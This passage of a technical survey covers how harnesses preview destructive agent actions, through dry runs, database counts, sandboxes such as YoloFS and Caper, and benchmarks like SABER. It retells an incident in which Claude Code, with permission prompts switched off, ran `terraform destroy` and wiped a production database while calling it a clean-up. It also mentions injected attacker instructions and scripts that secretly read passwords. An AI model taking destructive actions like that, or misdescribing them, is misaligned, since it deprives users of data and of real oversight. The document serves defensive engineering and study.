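Azure's what-if has a weakness similar to Terraform's phantom changes. When it can't evaluate a template expression before deployment, it may list a setting as changing even though the value will stay the same.

For Kubernetes, the server dry run is much more informative than the client one because the request goes through the cluster's own checks, although some add-ons called webhooks limit this. The server dry run still shows only the object that would be stored. If an agent reduces the number of copies of a program from five to zero, the dry run shows an object with the number zero. The harness itself has to add the consequence the approver cares about, which is that the cluster would then stop all five copies.

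The EC2 dry-run flag is the easiest to misread. When a caller has permission to delete a server, a dry run returns a message that the request would have succeeded. The flag tests only permission, so the message would be the same for an unused test machine and the company's main server. An agent could truthfully report that the dry run succeeded without telling an approver anything about the consequences.

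### The deletion of DataTalks.Club

On the evening of 26 February 2026, Claude Code deleted the production systems of DataTalks.Club, an online course platform. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He was adding a new website to the platform's existing Terraform project to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although Claude had advised him to keep the two separate. He was using a new laptop, and the Terraform state file was still on the old one.

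Claude ran `terraform plan`, which returned a long list of resources to create. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev put the number at a hundred, when he had expected five or six. Terraform had calculated the plan correctly from an empty state file, but the plan didn't match the cloud, where the infrastructure already existed. The number alone alerted him, but he had switched off Claude Code's permission prompts, and the agent was already applying the plan while he thought about it. He stopped it after it had created some duplicates.

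Claude then started deleting the duplicates individually. Meanwhile, Grigorev copied his old Terraform folder to the new laptop, and the agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the one for production, which he didn't notice. When the agent had trouble with some deletions, it proposed `terraform destroy`, saying that Terraform had created the resources and could remove them more cleanly. Grigorev found this logical and let it run. The command deleted the database, the network, the load balancers and the rest of the platform, along with two and a half years of homework and projects and the automated backups. AWS support found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored the database about 24 hours later, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

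Fortune (2026) attributed the incident to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake, a missing state file, explains the duplicates but not the deletion, which required the production state file to be in the folder when the agent ran the command.

Grigorev doesn't mention seeing a plan for the deletion, so we have to infer what one would have shown. In destroy mode, Terraform plans to delete every object in the state file. With the production file in place, the plan would have listed the course database and the other production systems, and probably none of the duplicates he wanted to remove. Grigorev teaches Terraform, so he would very likely have recognised the names if he had read them. The agent described a clean-up of temporary resources, and the command `terraform destroy` doesn't name any resources.

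He might still have missed that the backups would be deleted. He didn't know that AWS deletes a database's automated backups along with it, and a destroy plan would at best have included this as one setting among dozens. A description of the consequences could have opened with "Deletes the DataTalks.Club production database and all its automated backups."

Grigorev now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself. He has moved the state file to shared storage and keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage. He has also turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, which works even if nobody reads the plan.

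## Previewing database and command-line operations

Databases have no direct equivalent of `terraform plan`. In SQL, the language most databases use, the row count for a `DELETE` command is reported only after the command has run. To describe a deletion beforehand, a harness can count the matching rows with a query, get an estimate from the database, or run the deletion in a transaction and undo it.

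Suppose an online shop has 50,000 customers in its database, and someone asks an agent to clear out the inactive ones. The agent proposes this command:

```
DELETE FROM customers
WHERE status = 'inactive' AND last_login < '2023-01-01';
```

The condition matches 1,204 customers. The database also has a cascade rule, so deleting a customer deletes that customer's orders. These customers placed 18,330 orders, which the shop's accountant still needs. Neither the rule nor the orders appear in the command, so the approver needs a sentence like "Deletes 1,204 customers and their 18,330 orders."

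### Counting the matching rows

The simplest way to preview a deletion is to replace `DELETE` with `SELECT count(*)` and keep the condition. The query returns 1,204, the exact number of matching rows when it runs, and changes nothing. It can be slow on a very large table because the database may have to read every row.

A count is a good way to catch a condition that is too broad or missing. In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, a deletion without a `WHERE` condition empties the table, as PostgreSQL's *DELETE* explains. The count would then be 50,000, so the prompt should show the table's size next to the number of matches. The harness should also build the counting query from the agent's own command, because a query the agent writes separately might have a different condition from the deletion.

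The count leaves out the orders because the query covers only the customers table. A harness can fix this by looking up the cascade rules, which the database stores in a standard form, and counting the matching customers' orders. If deleting an order also deletes its payments, the harness needs another query to count them.

Triggers are harder to handle. A trigger is a small program that the database runs automatically when rows change, and it can do almost anything its author wants, including cancelling part of the deletion. If the shop has a trigger that protects customers with an open complaint, PostgreSQL will delete fewer than the 1,204 customers that match.

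### Planner estimates

Before a database runs a command, its planner chooses how to find the rows, for instance by reading the whole table or using an index. To choose, it estimates how many rows will match. In PostgreSQL, putting `EXPLAIN` before a command prints the plan and this estimate without running the command. This usually takes milliseconds, however large the table is.

PostgreSQL's *EXPLAIN* documentation notes that the statistics behind the estimates come from a random sample and can be out of date after large changes. Even perfect statistics on each column can produce a bad estimate, because PostgreSQL normally assumes that conditions are independent. Suppose 6% of the shop's 50,000 customers are inactive and 5% haven't logged in since 2023. The planner's estimate for customers who meet both conditions is 50,000 × 0.06 × 0.05 = 150 rows. But inactive customers are much less likely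 to log in, so the true number is 1,204, about eight times as many.

Leis, Gubichev and colleagues, in *How Good Are Query Optimizers, Really?* (2015), measured how large these errors get. They loaded data about films and actors into five database systems, wrote 113 queries that each combine several tables, and compared the planners' estimates with the true counts. Their measure of error is the factor by which an estimate is wrong:

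*q* = max(*estimate* / *true count*, *true count* / *estimate*)

If the true count is 100, estimates of 10 and 1,000 both have an error of 10.

For conditions on a single table, PostgreSQL's median error was 1.00, so at least half of its estimates were almost exactly right. But one in twenty was wrong by a factor of about six or more, and the worst was wrong by a factor of 207. The worst estimate from one of the commercial systems was wrong by a factor of 104,000.

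Joins, which match rows in one table with rows in another, made the estimates much worse. PostgreSQL was wrong by a factor of ten or more in 16% of estimates with one join, 32% with two and 52% with three. An agent's deletion can easily involve a join, for example if it selects customers by what they ordered.

On queries with several joins, most of the systems tended to underestimate the number of rows, which is the more dangerous error for an approver. But a harness can't correct for this by scaling the estimates up, because *Still Asking* (2025), by the same researchers, reports the opposite tendency on a newer set of queries called SQLStorm. The researchers also don't claim that their 113 queries represent real workloads. Machine-learning methods have produced better estimates on benchmarks, but few commercial databases use them, partly because they take a lot of resources to train and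 adapt poorly when the data changes.

A query planner uses row estimates only to choose a fast way of finding the rows, so it can tolerate errors that would mislead an approver. When counting would take too long, an estimate is still useful because it can often distinguish a deletion of dozens of rows from one of millions, but the prompt should label it as an estimate.

### Running the deletion and rolling it back

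A transaction is a group of changes that the database either commits together or rolls back together. A harness can start one, run the deletion, see what changed and roll back. In PostgreSQL, with the results shown as comments, this looks as follows:

```
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM customers
WHERE status = 'inactive' AND last_login < '2023-01-01';
-- DELETE 1204

SELECT relname, n_tup_del FROM pg_stat_xact_user_tables
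WHERE n_tup_del > 0;
-- customers    1204
-- orders      18330
ROLLBACK;
```

The deletion's result, `DELETE 1204`, counts only rows in the table named in the command. PostgreSQL deletes the orders through separate internal commands and doesn't add those rows to the count. The orders appear only because the harness also queries the per-table counters that PostgreSQL keeps for the current transaction.

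| Preview | Customers | Orders | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count query | 1,204 | Not shown without a second query | Reading the rows |
| Planner estimate | About 150 | Not shown | Almost nothing |
| Rolled-back deletion, using the returned row count | 1,204 | Not shown | The full work of the deletion, plus locks |
| Rolled-back deletion, using the per-table counters | 1,204 | 18,330 | The same |

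SQLite, a small database built into many apps, also leaves cascades out of its basic count, which covers only the rows a command changes directly. It keeps a separate running total that includes cascades and triggers, according to SQLite's *Total Number Of Rows Modified*. In the example, that total would rise by 19,534, and subtracting the 1,204 customers leaves the 18,330 orders. But the total doesn't distinguish between tables. If a trigger also wrote a log entry for each deleted customer, the total would rise by another 1,204.

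In MySQL, another popular database, cascades used to be even harder to see. Oracle's *No More Hidden Changes* explains that before version 9.6, MySQL's storage engine performed them internally and often didn't record them in the binary log, the record of changes that other systems read to stay up to date. A harness that ran the deletion on a copy of the database and read this log could have found 1,204 deleted customers and no deleted orders. Version 9.6 logs the cascaded changes, but administrators can temporarily switch back to the old method.

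In MySQL, a setting now determines whether a cascade runs triggers. Suppose the shop has a trigger that writes an audit record for every deleted order. Before version 9.7, a cascade from the customers table never ran it. Oracle's *No More Silent Foreign Key Cascades* describes a new option that makes cascades run such triggers. The option is off by default, and each session can set it separately. If it is off during the preview and on during the real deletion, the preview will omit 18,330 new audit records.

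PostgreSQL's `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` looks like a preview, but it runs the command in order to report actual row counts instead of estimates. An agent that puts it before a `DELETE` deletes the rows, unless it does so in a transaction and rolls back. A harness that automatically approves every command beginning with `EXPLAIN` would therefore allow deletions too. Even inside a transaction, the output can mislead, because it lists the cascade rule with 1,204 calls, one for each customer, and doesn't give the number of orders.

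### What a rollback leaves behind

PostgreSQL keeps the deleted rows locked until the rollback. Other programs can still read them but can't change them. If one of the 1,204 customers places an order, the website has to wait, because PostgreSQL can't add an order for a customer whose deletion is pending. A harness should therefore roll back before it shows the prompt. After approval, it can run the deletion in a new transaction and commit only if the per-table counts match the approved ones. This catches most changes made in the meantime, but it misses those that leave the counts the same.

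A rollback doesn't reset sequences, the counters that databases use to number new rows. Crunchy Data's *Sequence Manipulation Functions* explains that PostgreSQL never reclaims a number it has issued, because other transactions would then have to wait. If a harness previews the creation of 500 invoices, the next real invoice number will be 500 higher than expected. That is usually harmless, although an auditor may ask about the gap. The `setval` function, which sets a counter to a chosen value, is more dangerous. The new value is immediately visible to other transactions and remains after a rollback, so an agent that previews restarting the invoice numbers at 1 actually restarts them.

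A rollback also can't undo anything a trigger has done outside the database. Suppose a trigger contacts a newsletter service to unsubscribe each deleted customer. Previewing the deletion would unsubscribe 1,204 people, and the rollback would restore only their customer records. Careful developers avoid this by having the trigger write its requests to a table, so that another program can send them after the commit. A rollback removes these requests before they are sent, but the harness has to read the table before rolling back, or the approver won't learn that the real deletion would contact the service.

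PostgreSQL lets developers postpone certain triggers until the commit, so they don't run in a preview that the harness rolls back. The harness can force them to run early with `SET CONSTRAINTS ALL IMMEDIATE`. It should look up the triggers on every affected table before running the preview. If one of them might contact an outside system, it is safer to count the affected rows or test the operation on a copy of the database without network access.

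### Schema migrations

A schema migration changes the structure of a database, for example by adding a column or changing a column's data type. Migration checkers, such as Squawk for PostgreSQL, read the migration script and warn about commands known to cause trouble. Because Squawk works from the script, it can flag a dropped column, but its warning doesn't show whether the column is empty or holds 41,000 phone numbers. A harness can run a query to count the values in the column and include the number in the prompt.

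A migration script sometimes drops a database column that the user only wanted to rename. Django, a Python web framework, generates migrations by comparing the program's old and new data models. If one field has disappeared and a similar one has appeared, Django prompts the programmer to confirm whether the field was renamed. Agents often run commands in a mode that doesn't allow prompts, and Django then generates a migration that deletes the old column with its data and adds an empty one.

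Other migrations keep the data but make the application unavailable. When PostgreSQL changes a column from ordinary to large integers, it rewrites the whole table, and no other program can read or write to it until the rewrite finishes. This may take a moment on a table with a thousand rows and hours on one with a billion. A checker can recognise the command, but the harness has to add the table's size to the preview.

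Even a very quick change to a table can block an application. In PostgreSQL, most changes to a table's structure need exclusive access, so the change waits for running queries on that table to finish, and new queries wait behind the change. If a report that reads the table takes ten minutes, the application may be down for ten minutes. A checker can't predict this from the script alone, because it depends on what else is running at the time.

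PostgreSQL can roll back most schema changes, but a trial run on the live database would block other programs just as the real migration would. A trial run is worse in MySQL, which commits the open transaction before most schema changes, so a later rollback does nothing. A harness that ran a trial deletion and then a trial schema change in one transaction would make both permanent.

Some migration tools have a no-op mode. gh-ost, GitHub's tool for changing large MySQL tables, builds a new version of the table alongside the old one. Unless the user adds `--execute`, gh-ost creates an empty table with the new structure, checks that the migration is valid and stops before copying any rows. This check finds many errors, but not those that depend on the data, such as a value that is too long for its new column.

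### Dry-run flags on the command line

Many command-line programs have a dry-run option that prints what the program would do without doing it. The quality of the preview depends on how carefully the program's author wrote this option, because the program, not the shell, produces the preview.

rsync, which copies folders, has one of the better versions. With `--delete`, it also removes files from the destination that no longer exist in the source. Suppose an agent proposes `rsync -a --delete photos/ backup/` while the drive that holds the photos is disconnected, so that `photos/` is an empty folder. The real command would erase the backup, and a dry run would list every file in it as a deletion. rsync's developers treat any difference between the dry run's itemised list and the real one as a bug, apart from unusual cases such as a failing disk. However, the `-n` option alone prints no list,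 so the harness also has to ask for one with `-v` or `-i`. Otherwise, an approver could take the silence to mean that nothing would change.

`git clean` deletes files that the version-control program Git isn't tracking, which are often impossible to recover because Git has no copy of them. A dry run with `git clean -n` prints lines such as "Would remove notes.txt". But if the agent proposes `git clean -fdx`, this preview can omit files that the command would delete. The `d` adds whole folders, and the `x` adds files that Git normally ignores, such as a settings file containing passwords. The harness should therefore add `-n` to the agent's exact command instead of writing a new one. Even then, Git may list a folder as a single line, however many files it contains.

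Microsoft's PowerShell has a standard option, `-WhatIf`, for commands that support it. Adding it to a deletion command prints the name of each target without deleting anything. Programmers who write their own commands have to declare support for the option and write a check before each change. If a programmer declares support but forgets a check, PowerShell still accepts `-WhatIf`. Built-in commands that the programmer's command runs will usually still only preview their changes, but if it calls an outside program to delete a folder, the folder will be deleted.

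A harness can't preview every command by adding `-n`, because the flag's meaning varies between commands. `cp -n` still copies files but doesn't overwrite existing ones. The standard `rm` command has no dry run. Make has one, and `make -n clean` would usually have shown whether a project's "clean" deletes `build/` or `src/`. But Make runs some lines even during a dry run, including any marked with a plus sign, so a malicious Makefile could do damage during the preview.

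Python's package installer, pip, carries a similar risk. To work out what it would install, `pip install --dry-run` may have to run a package's build script, which can contain any code. A harness should run dry runs in a sandbox unless they are known to be harmless.

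## Running the action in a sandbox or snapshot first

A dry run depends on the tool's author having written a good one, and many commands have none. The alternative is to run the real command somewhere its changes aren't yet final. The harness then records what the command did, without having to work out how it did it. Security researchers explored this idea for untrusted programs as early as 2003, according to *Tether* (2026), which applies it to agents. The usual sequence is:

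1. The harness takes a snapshot of the files.
2. It runs the command in a sandbox.
3. It records the effects, such as changed files and attempted network connections.
4. An approver compares the effects with the user's request.
5. The harness commits the changes, or discards them and restores the snapshot.

Systems differ most in who checks the effects and when. In YoloFS, the agent sees them after each command, and the user reviews them all at the end. In Caper, built by Wu and colleagues, a separate model judges the effects before the agent receives any output.

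### How YoloFS stages changes

Zhong and colleagues' file system, YoloFS, sits between the agent and the user's ordinary files on Linux. The agent's commands run with YoloFS as their entire disk, so even a compiled program can't bypass it. When a program opens an existing file to change it, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store, and the program edits the copy. When a program deletes a file, YoloFS only marks it as absent. The agent sees all its changes on the disk, but the user's real files stay the same.

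YoloFS also keeps a journal that records each time a program writes, deletes or renames something, along with what was at that path before. At the end of the session, YoloFS replays the journal to calculate the net changes, which leave out any temporary file that a program created and later deleted. The user then commits or discards the changes, which the agent can't do.

By default, YoloFS takes a snapshot after every command by adding a marker to the journal. The entries between two consecutive markers are one command's changes. YoloFS shows the agent a summary of these changes, and the agent can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong. The journal keeps the abandoned changes, so the agent can undo a mistaken rollback and the user can see what happened.

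Restoring a snapshot doesn't help once a program has read a secret. YoloFS can therefore pause a program that tries to open a sensitive file and ask the user for permission. The prompt shows the path, the operation and the program's name. For example, it might show that a build script is trying to read `~/.ssh/id_rsa`, a private key for logging in to other computers. The user can allow or deny that one request or set a rule for the path, and YoloFS refuses access if nobody answers in time. The prompt can describe the effect before it happens without predicting it, because the program has already tried to open that file.

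All this adds little time. Reading and writing a large file was about as fast as on an ordinary Linux file system. In a trial based on real work on the Linux kernel, the main added delay was 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files.

### The 11 hidden-damage tasks and 112 routine tasks

Zhong and colleagues tested whether agents would notice damage that a command's name doesn't suggest. In each of 11 tasks, the user asked for something routine, such as checking code style, but the project's own tool also deleted or overwrote files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user first in the eleventh. With YoloFS, it noticed the damage and restored the files in eight of the 11, without being told to look for destructive changes.

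In the other three tasks, Claude Code saw the changes and accepted them. One script copied the source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original. Claude Code mentioned the deletion but considered it a normal part of deployment. The researchers call these cases "user-correctable" because the changes were still waiting for the user's review. But no users took part, and a hurried person might accept the same explanation. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so an unexpected deletion was easy to spot.

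One test measured how often each product interrupts the user during 112 routine tasks, each a single file operation such as copying a file from outside the project. Claude Code with YoloFS completed 99% of the tasks and asked for permission an average of 0.4 times per task. Without YoloFS, it completed 98% and asked 0.9 times. Codex completed every task and also asked 0.4 times.

A program answered all the requests, choosing "allow" and "don't ask again" wherever it could. The count covers only requests that make the agent wait, so it leaves out the final review that YoloFS requires. YoloFS interrupts people less than Claude Code alone, but the test can't show whether it saves them effort overall.

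### How Caper turns a trace into a report

Caper runs each shell command in a container, an isolated environment with its own files, with the network switched off. Before the command starts, Caper takes a snapshot of the container. It then records the command's system calls, the requests it makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a server. Compiled programs have to make these requests too, so Caper can observe their effects without reading their code.

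The resulting trace is far too long to read, mostly because programs open many files just to start up. Caper shortens it in several steps:

- It subtracts the routine accesses that it recorded when the container started.
- It compares the files before and after the command and lists what changed. For small text files, it includes the changed lines.
- It lists attempted network connections and any output meant for the agent. Next to each, it names the files that the same process had read earlier, since the data may have come from them.
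- It lists any password files or private keys that the command read, even if the command then did nothing with them.
- It groups repeated events, aiming for a report of 4 KiB and never exceeding 8 KiB. It states how many events it left out and whether the command finished.

In one SABER task, the agent runs `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`, which sounds like it checks the project's dependencies. The trace was 165 KB and the report was 3.4 KB. According to the report, the script read `.env`, a file that often contains passwords. It also printed some text and tried to reach three network addresses. It changed no files, so a preview that listed only file changes would have been empty.

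The report leaves some doubt about what the script was doing. A process read `.env` before printing text, but that doesn't prove the text contained a password. All the connection attempts used port 53, which computers use to look up domain names. The lookup failed because the network was off, so the report probably doesn't show where the data would have gone.

The approver, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, receives the user's request, the conversation so far, the raw command and the report. It is instructed to ignore orders that appear in files or output, and not to treat a missing effect as proof of safety. In this case it blocked the command because reading passwords and contacting outside addresses went beyond a dependency check.

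If the approver allows a command, Caper keeps the changed container and passes the output to the agent. The command runs only once, so the approver judges the same run that takes effect. If the approver blocks it, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason, so it can try something safer. Because Caper holds back the output until the decision, the agent never sees a password that a blocked command printed.

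### Results on SABER and YoloFS-Ext

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on two benchmarks. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) contains 716 tasks in which a coding agent works on a realistic software project. Some projects contain an attacker's instructions. In others, the agent might choose a reckless method on its own, such as resetting a whole database, or carry out a request that is dangerous according to the project's own notes. Scoring is based on the commands the agent ran and the state they left behind. Of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested without an approver, the best safely completed only 31.0% of the tasks.

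Wu and colleagues tested Caper on the 682 tasks that need only a shell. They also corrected the automatic judge, which sometimes counted harmless actions as harmful, such as when an agent wrote a script without running it. Caper had the lowest harm rate under both the original and corrected judges.

The other benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, expands the hidden-damage tasks from the YoloFS study. In its 102 dangerous tasks, the project's tool does what the user asked but also deletes or overwrites an unrelated file. The damaging code may be in a readable script, behind a Makefile, at the end of a chain of scripts or in a compiled program. Each dangerous task has a harmless twin with the same request, command and files, except that the tool does no damage. An approver that sees only the request and the command cannot tell the twins apart.

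In the table, harm means the share of tasks that ended in damage or a leak. The text-based approvers include Claude Code's built-in one. Every row uses GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent.

| Approver | Harm on SABER | Harm on YoloFS-Ext | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Five text-based approvers | 14.8–18.8% | 62.7–94.1% | 0–15.7% |
| None, but the agent sees YoloFS summaries | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |
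| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The fairest comparison is between Claude Code's built-in approver and Caper, with the same agent and approving model. On SABER, harm was 14.8% with the built-in approver and 10.0% with Caper. On YoloFS-Ext, Caper cut it from 62.7% to 6.9%. The second drop is so large partly because YoloFS-Ext consists entirely of damage that isn't apparent from the command. SABER has a broader mix of dangers, so its smaller improvement is probably a better guide to ordinary work.

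Caper also stopped some useful work. On SABER, the agent safely completed 48.6% of tasks with Caper and 57.4% without an approver. It declined or paused 19.1% of tasks with Caper, up from 9.1% without an approver. Caper blocked at least one command in 78.8% of the SABER tasks, but we don't know how many of these blocks were necessary because SABER has no matching harmless tasks for comparison.

The 1.0% figure for YoloFS-Ext is narrow because it includes only twins in which Caper blocked the command that completes the task. Caper blocked some command in 107 tasks, but only 102 of the 204 tasks were dangerous, so it must have blocked a command in at least five twins.

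The YoloFS row shows how much the outcome depends on the agent noticing a problem. The agent restored an earlier state in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and only three of those ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 in which it restored nothing. Wu and colleagues conclude that someone other than the agent should judge the effects before the commit. That seems right for unattended agents. However, the version of YoloFS they tested blocked nothing and left out the user's final review, so the results don't show how well YoloFS protects someone who uses it as intended.

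### Predicted effects against observed effects

Running every command in a sandbox takes some engineering, so having a model predict the effects would be more convenient. Wu and colleagues tested this on YoloFS-Ext, changing only the information given to the approver. GPT-5.6 Luna made the predictions after reading the command and up to 16 files that the command referred to, directly or through other files. It couldn't read compiled programs.

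| The approver receives | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predictions prevented about as much harm as observations. The gap between 3.9% and 7.8% is only four tasks, and each task ran only once, so it is weak evidence that predictions are safer. But the approver with predictions still blocked most of the harmless twins.

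Wu and colleagues explain that a prediction leaves the approver uncertain. A prediction of possible damage is enough for a cautious approver to block a dangerous command. To allow a harmless command, the approver needs good evidence that it has no other effects. A record of a trial run provides that evidence, at least for that run, but a prediction doesn't.

The approver blocked 63 of the 102 harmless twins (61.8%) both with and without predictions, because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. When the tool was a readable script, predictions lowered the share blocked from 65.4% to 46.2%. When the tool was a compiled program, they raised it from 83.3% to 100%, because the predicting model had no code to read. Unreadable code can't fully explain why the approver blocked harmless twins, though, since it still blocked nearly half of those with readable scripts when it had predictions.

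Removing the changed lines from the report raised harm from 7.8% to 13.7%. The approver still caught deletions about as well as before, but ten overwriting tasks ended in harm instead of three. The shorter report shows only that an overwritten file's size has changed, which is normal for a file that someone is working on.

Surprisingly, Caper did best when the approver saw only the command and its observed effects, without the user's request. Harm fell to 1.0%, and the approver blocked no harmless twins. This is probably because the damaged file in the benchmark is always unrelated to the request, so the approver can recognise the damage without knowing what the user wanted. In ordinary work, the user may have asked for a folder to be deleted, and the approver couldn't know that without seeing the request.

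Observed effects also didn't make up for a weaker approving model. When that model was given the effects, it blocked 4.9% of the harmless twins instead of 53.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The added information seems to have made it more likely to allow both harmful and harmless commands.

The reports are short and quick to produce. On SABER, the median report was 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the raw trace. The sandbox added about 0.5 seconds to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. The approving model took a median of 3.2 seconds to decide, about the same as without a report.

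The approver in all of these experiments was a model, so the results don't measure how well people would decide with the same reports. People would probably need a different report. When Caper blocked a database migration that would also have deleted three tables, its report showed only that the database file had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB. The model correctly suspected data loss. For a person, the harness should open both versions of the database and name the missing tables.

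### Effects that no rollback can recall

A rollback restores only what the harness controls. *Cordon* (2026) distinguishes local changes, which a system can reverse, from effects that reach someone outside, such as messages and network requests. If a command emails a spreadsheet to 46 people, restoring the sender's files doesn't remove the spreadsheet from the recipients' inboxes. Nor does a rollback undo a payment, a leaked password or a change to a remote service. A harness therefore has to block these effects at the edge of the sandbox during a trial run.

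Caper does this by switching off the network and reporting the attempted connections. A program that needs a reply from a server will then fail or do something different, so the trial run may miss its later effects. *Tether* instead holds each network request until the decision, then forwards or drops it. *Atomix* (2026) also holds back irreversible effects until the commit. For example, a script might make a payment and delete the unpaid order once the payment is confirmed. Holding the payment request would let the harness show the amount but not the deletion, because the script would still be waiting for confirmation.

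A harness could send a made-up confirmation so that the script continues. Wu and colleagues suggest a similar proxy that records requests and answers with placeholders. But the script's next steps then depend on the made-up reply. A real payment service might decline the card, and the script might handle that in a way nobody has observed. Caper marks simulated replies as simulated in its reports, and an approval prompt for a person should do the same.

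Allowing access only to trusted sites helps less than it seems to, because one site can offer both harmless and harmful operations. In *Aegis OS*, Zhao (2026) gives the example of an agent that needs GitHub to work on a company's code but could use the same access key to publish that code on a public page. Aegis OS, a system for running coding agents, therefore restricts each key to particular addresses and operations. It adds the real key only when a request leaves the sandbox, so programs inside the sandbox can't read it.

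### GoEx and undoing actions afterwards

Some effects can be undone by a reverse action, such as deleting a message after posting it. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) based an earlier system on reverse actions. They argue that people can judge the result of an action more easily than the code that produces it, so the system should run the action, show the result and let the user undo it.

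For calls to online services, GoEx looks up a reverse call in a table or asks a language model to write one. It records whether the reversal worked so it can avoid repeating a mistake. Developers who need a guarantee that calls can be reversed can fill in the table themselves and limit the agent to the calls in it.

For databases, GoEx offers two kinds of undo. It can keep a transaction open until the user decides, which makes the rollback reliable but can keep other users waiting. Or it can commit at once and rely on a reverse command that a model writes. GoEx tests that command on a miniature database, also written by the model, because copying the real one would take too many resources. If the miniature lacks the real database's triggers, a faulty reversal could look correct. For files, GoEx offers a similar choice between a reverse command and Git.

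Patil and colleagues accept that some actions can't be undone, mainly citing sent email. For these they propose "damage confinement", limiting in advance what the agent can reach. A user might let the agent read email but not send it. GoEx implements a basic version by checking which services the user's request mentions and giving the agent access only to those. A request that mentions Slack, a workplace messaging service, wouldn't give the agent access to the user's bank, but it could still let the agent message the wrong colleague.

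Deleting that message afterwards wouldn't make the colleague forget it. *Atomix* notes that compensating actions work only when every effect is reversible and has a correct reverse action. Only 27 of the 435 works that *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed included any way to roll back.

### Committing when the real files have changed

If someone edits the real files during the trial run or the review, copying the agent's version over them would erase those edits.

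Aegis OS uses a three-way merge to reconcile an agent's changes with edits other people make to the real files in the meantime. It gives each agent its own copy of the project and keeps a record of the starting version. At commit time, it compares the starting version, the agent's version and the current real files. If the agent and someone else changed different lines, Aegis OS combines the changes. If they changed the same lines in incompatible ways, it cancels the whole commit.

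Nobody has run the merged files. For example, the agent may have renamed a function while a colleague added a line that uses the old name. The two edits change different lines, but together they break the program. Aegis OS can check the merged version, such as by compiling it, before changing the real files. This will catch the renamed function but not every change in behaviour.

Because the real files don't change until the commit, Aegis OS needs only one approval per task. In 50 scripted tasks, this reduced prompts from 860 to 50. Zhao estimates that the user's waiting time fell from 71.7 minutes to 4.2, but this assumes five seconds per prompt in both cases. Reviewing a whole task's changes would surely take longer than reviewing one edit, so the real saving is probably smaller.

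Aegis OS can reduce prompts further with a "lease", which approves later commits for a set time. With a one-hour lease, the 50 tasks needed one prompt, so nobody reviewed the other 49 commits. A general lease sensibly excludes changes to files such as `Makefile` and `package.json`, which can contain commands that run later, outside the sandbox, when the user builds the project.

A harness that rehearses a command on a copy of a live system can't commit the results of the trial run. It has to run the command again on the real system, where the effects may differ. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes EffectMatch, which ties an approval to the current state and a single execution. Before committing, it compares the actual changes with the approved ones. In a test with 12 business tasks, it accepted every correct run and rejected the mismatches in all 39 combinations of task and fault.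 Neither SABER nor YoloFS-Ext tested programs built to mislead the check.

### Database branches

Agents often change files and a database together. If an agent creates a file and registers it in a database, restoring only the files leaves a database record for a file that no longer exists. *Planarian* (2026) therefore saves the local files and the remote data as one version and restores them together.

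Copying a large database for every trial would be slow, so some databases offer branches. *BranchBench* (2026) defines a branch as a named, isolated version of a database that can change independently and shares as much unchanged data as possible with the original. An agent could delete the online shop's 1,204 inactive customers on a branch, and the harness could count the missing orders without locking any rows that real customers need. For the same reason, testing a schema migration is safer on a branch than on the live database. The harness still has to block the branch's network access, or a trigger could unsubscribe the customers from the newsletter.

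At Neon, a database company, agents created 20 times as many branches as people did and rolled back 50 times as often, according to *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025). Those agents were trying out alternatives rather than preparing previews for an approver, but both uses need branches that are quick to create. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) reports that many of today's systems take seconds or minutes to create one.

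Committing a branch is harder than creating it. If the shop takes 30 new orders while someone reviews the deletion, replacing the live database with the branch would lose those orders, so the harness would have to merge the two versions or run the deletion again on the live data. *Authority at Commit Time* (2026) proposes a rule under which new orders from active customers needn't stop the deletion, but a login by one of the 1,204 customers would stop it, because the deletion depends on their login dates.

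## Effects predicted by language models

When a harness can't test an action beforehand, the remaining option is to have a language model predict what the action would do. A harness can't snapshot a bank's servers, for example, or try out a purchase on a copy of an online shop. Most websites and phone apps offer no dry run either, and a click often takes effect at once.

### Explanations and predictions

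An explanation restates a command or its purpose in plain language, while a prediction describes the state a particular action would produce from the current one. A prediction has to take the current project into account, but an explanation requires only the command, so it can be right in general and useless in the case at hand. For example, "updates the database structure" is a correct explanation of `make migrate` whether or not the migration also drops three tables.

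Users do ask for explanations. In the forum post *Make Reason Messages Human-Readable in Terminal Command Confirmations*, a Cursor user called king complained about an approval prompt that gave its reason as "Not in allowlist: top -c -b -n 1, head -50". King preferred messages such as "Checking server load as you requested" or "Migrating database tables into MySQL". A reply pointed out that the prompt gave the reason for requesting permission, not the reason for running the command. Both reasons are worth showing, but neither describes the command's effects, and king's migration message would be just as reassuring if the command were about to delete the tables.

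### One click on a web page

A world model takes the current state and a proposed action, and outputs the expected next state. Language models can do this for software because they are trained on so much text about how it behaves. ToolEmu, a test system from 2023, used a language model to simulate the outputs of tools, so that researchers could see how an agent would use them without having to build the tools.

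*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model to check each action of an agent that operates a computer. In the invented example below, which follows the paper's format, a user wants to change a date in a project tracker, and the agent is about to click a button.

| | Content |
|---|---|
| Input: request | Move the launch to 14 May |
| Input: current page | Launch form with the new date, a ticked box "Notify project team", and a "Save" button |
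| Input: recent steps | Opened the form, typed the date |
| Input: rules | Don't message other people unless the user asked for it |
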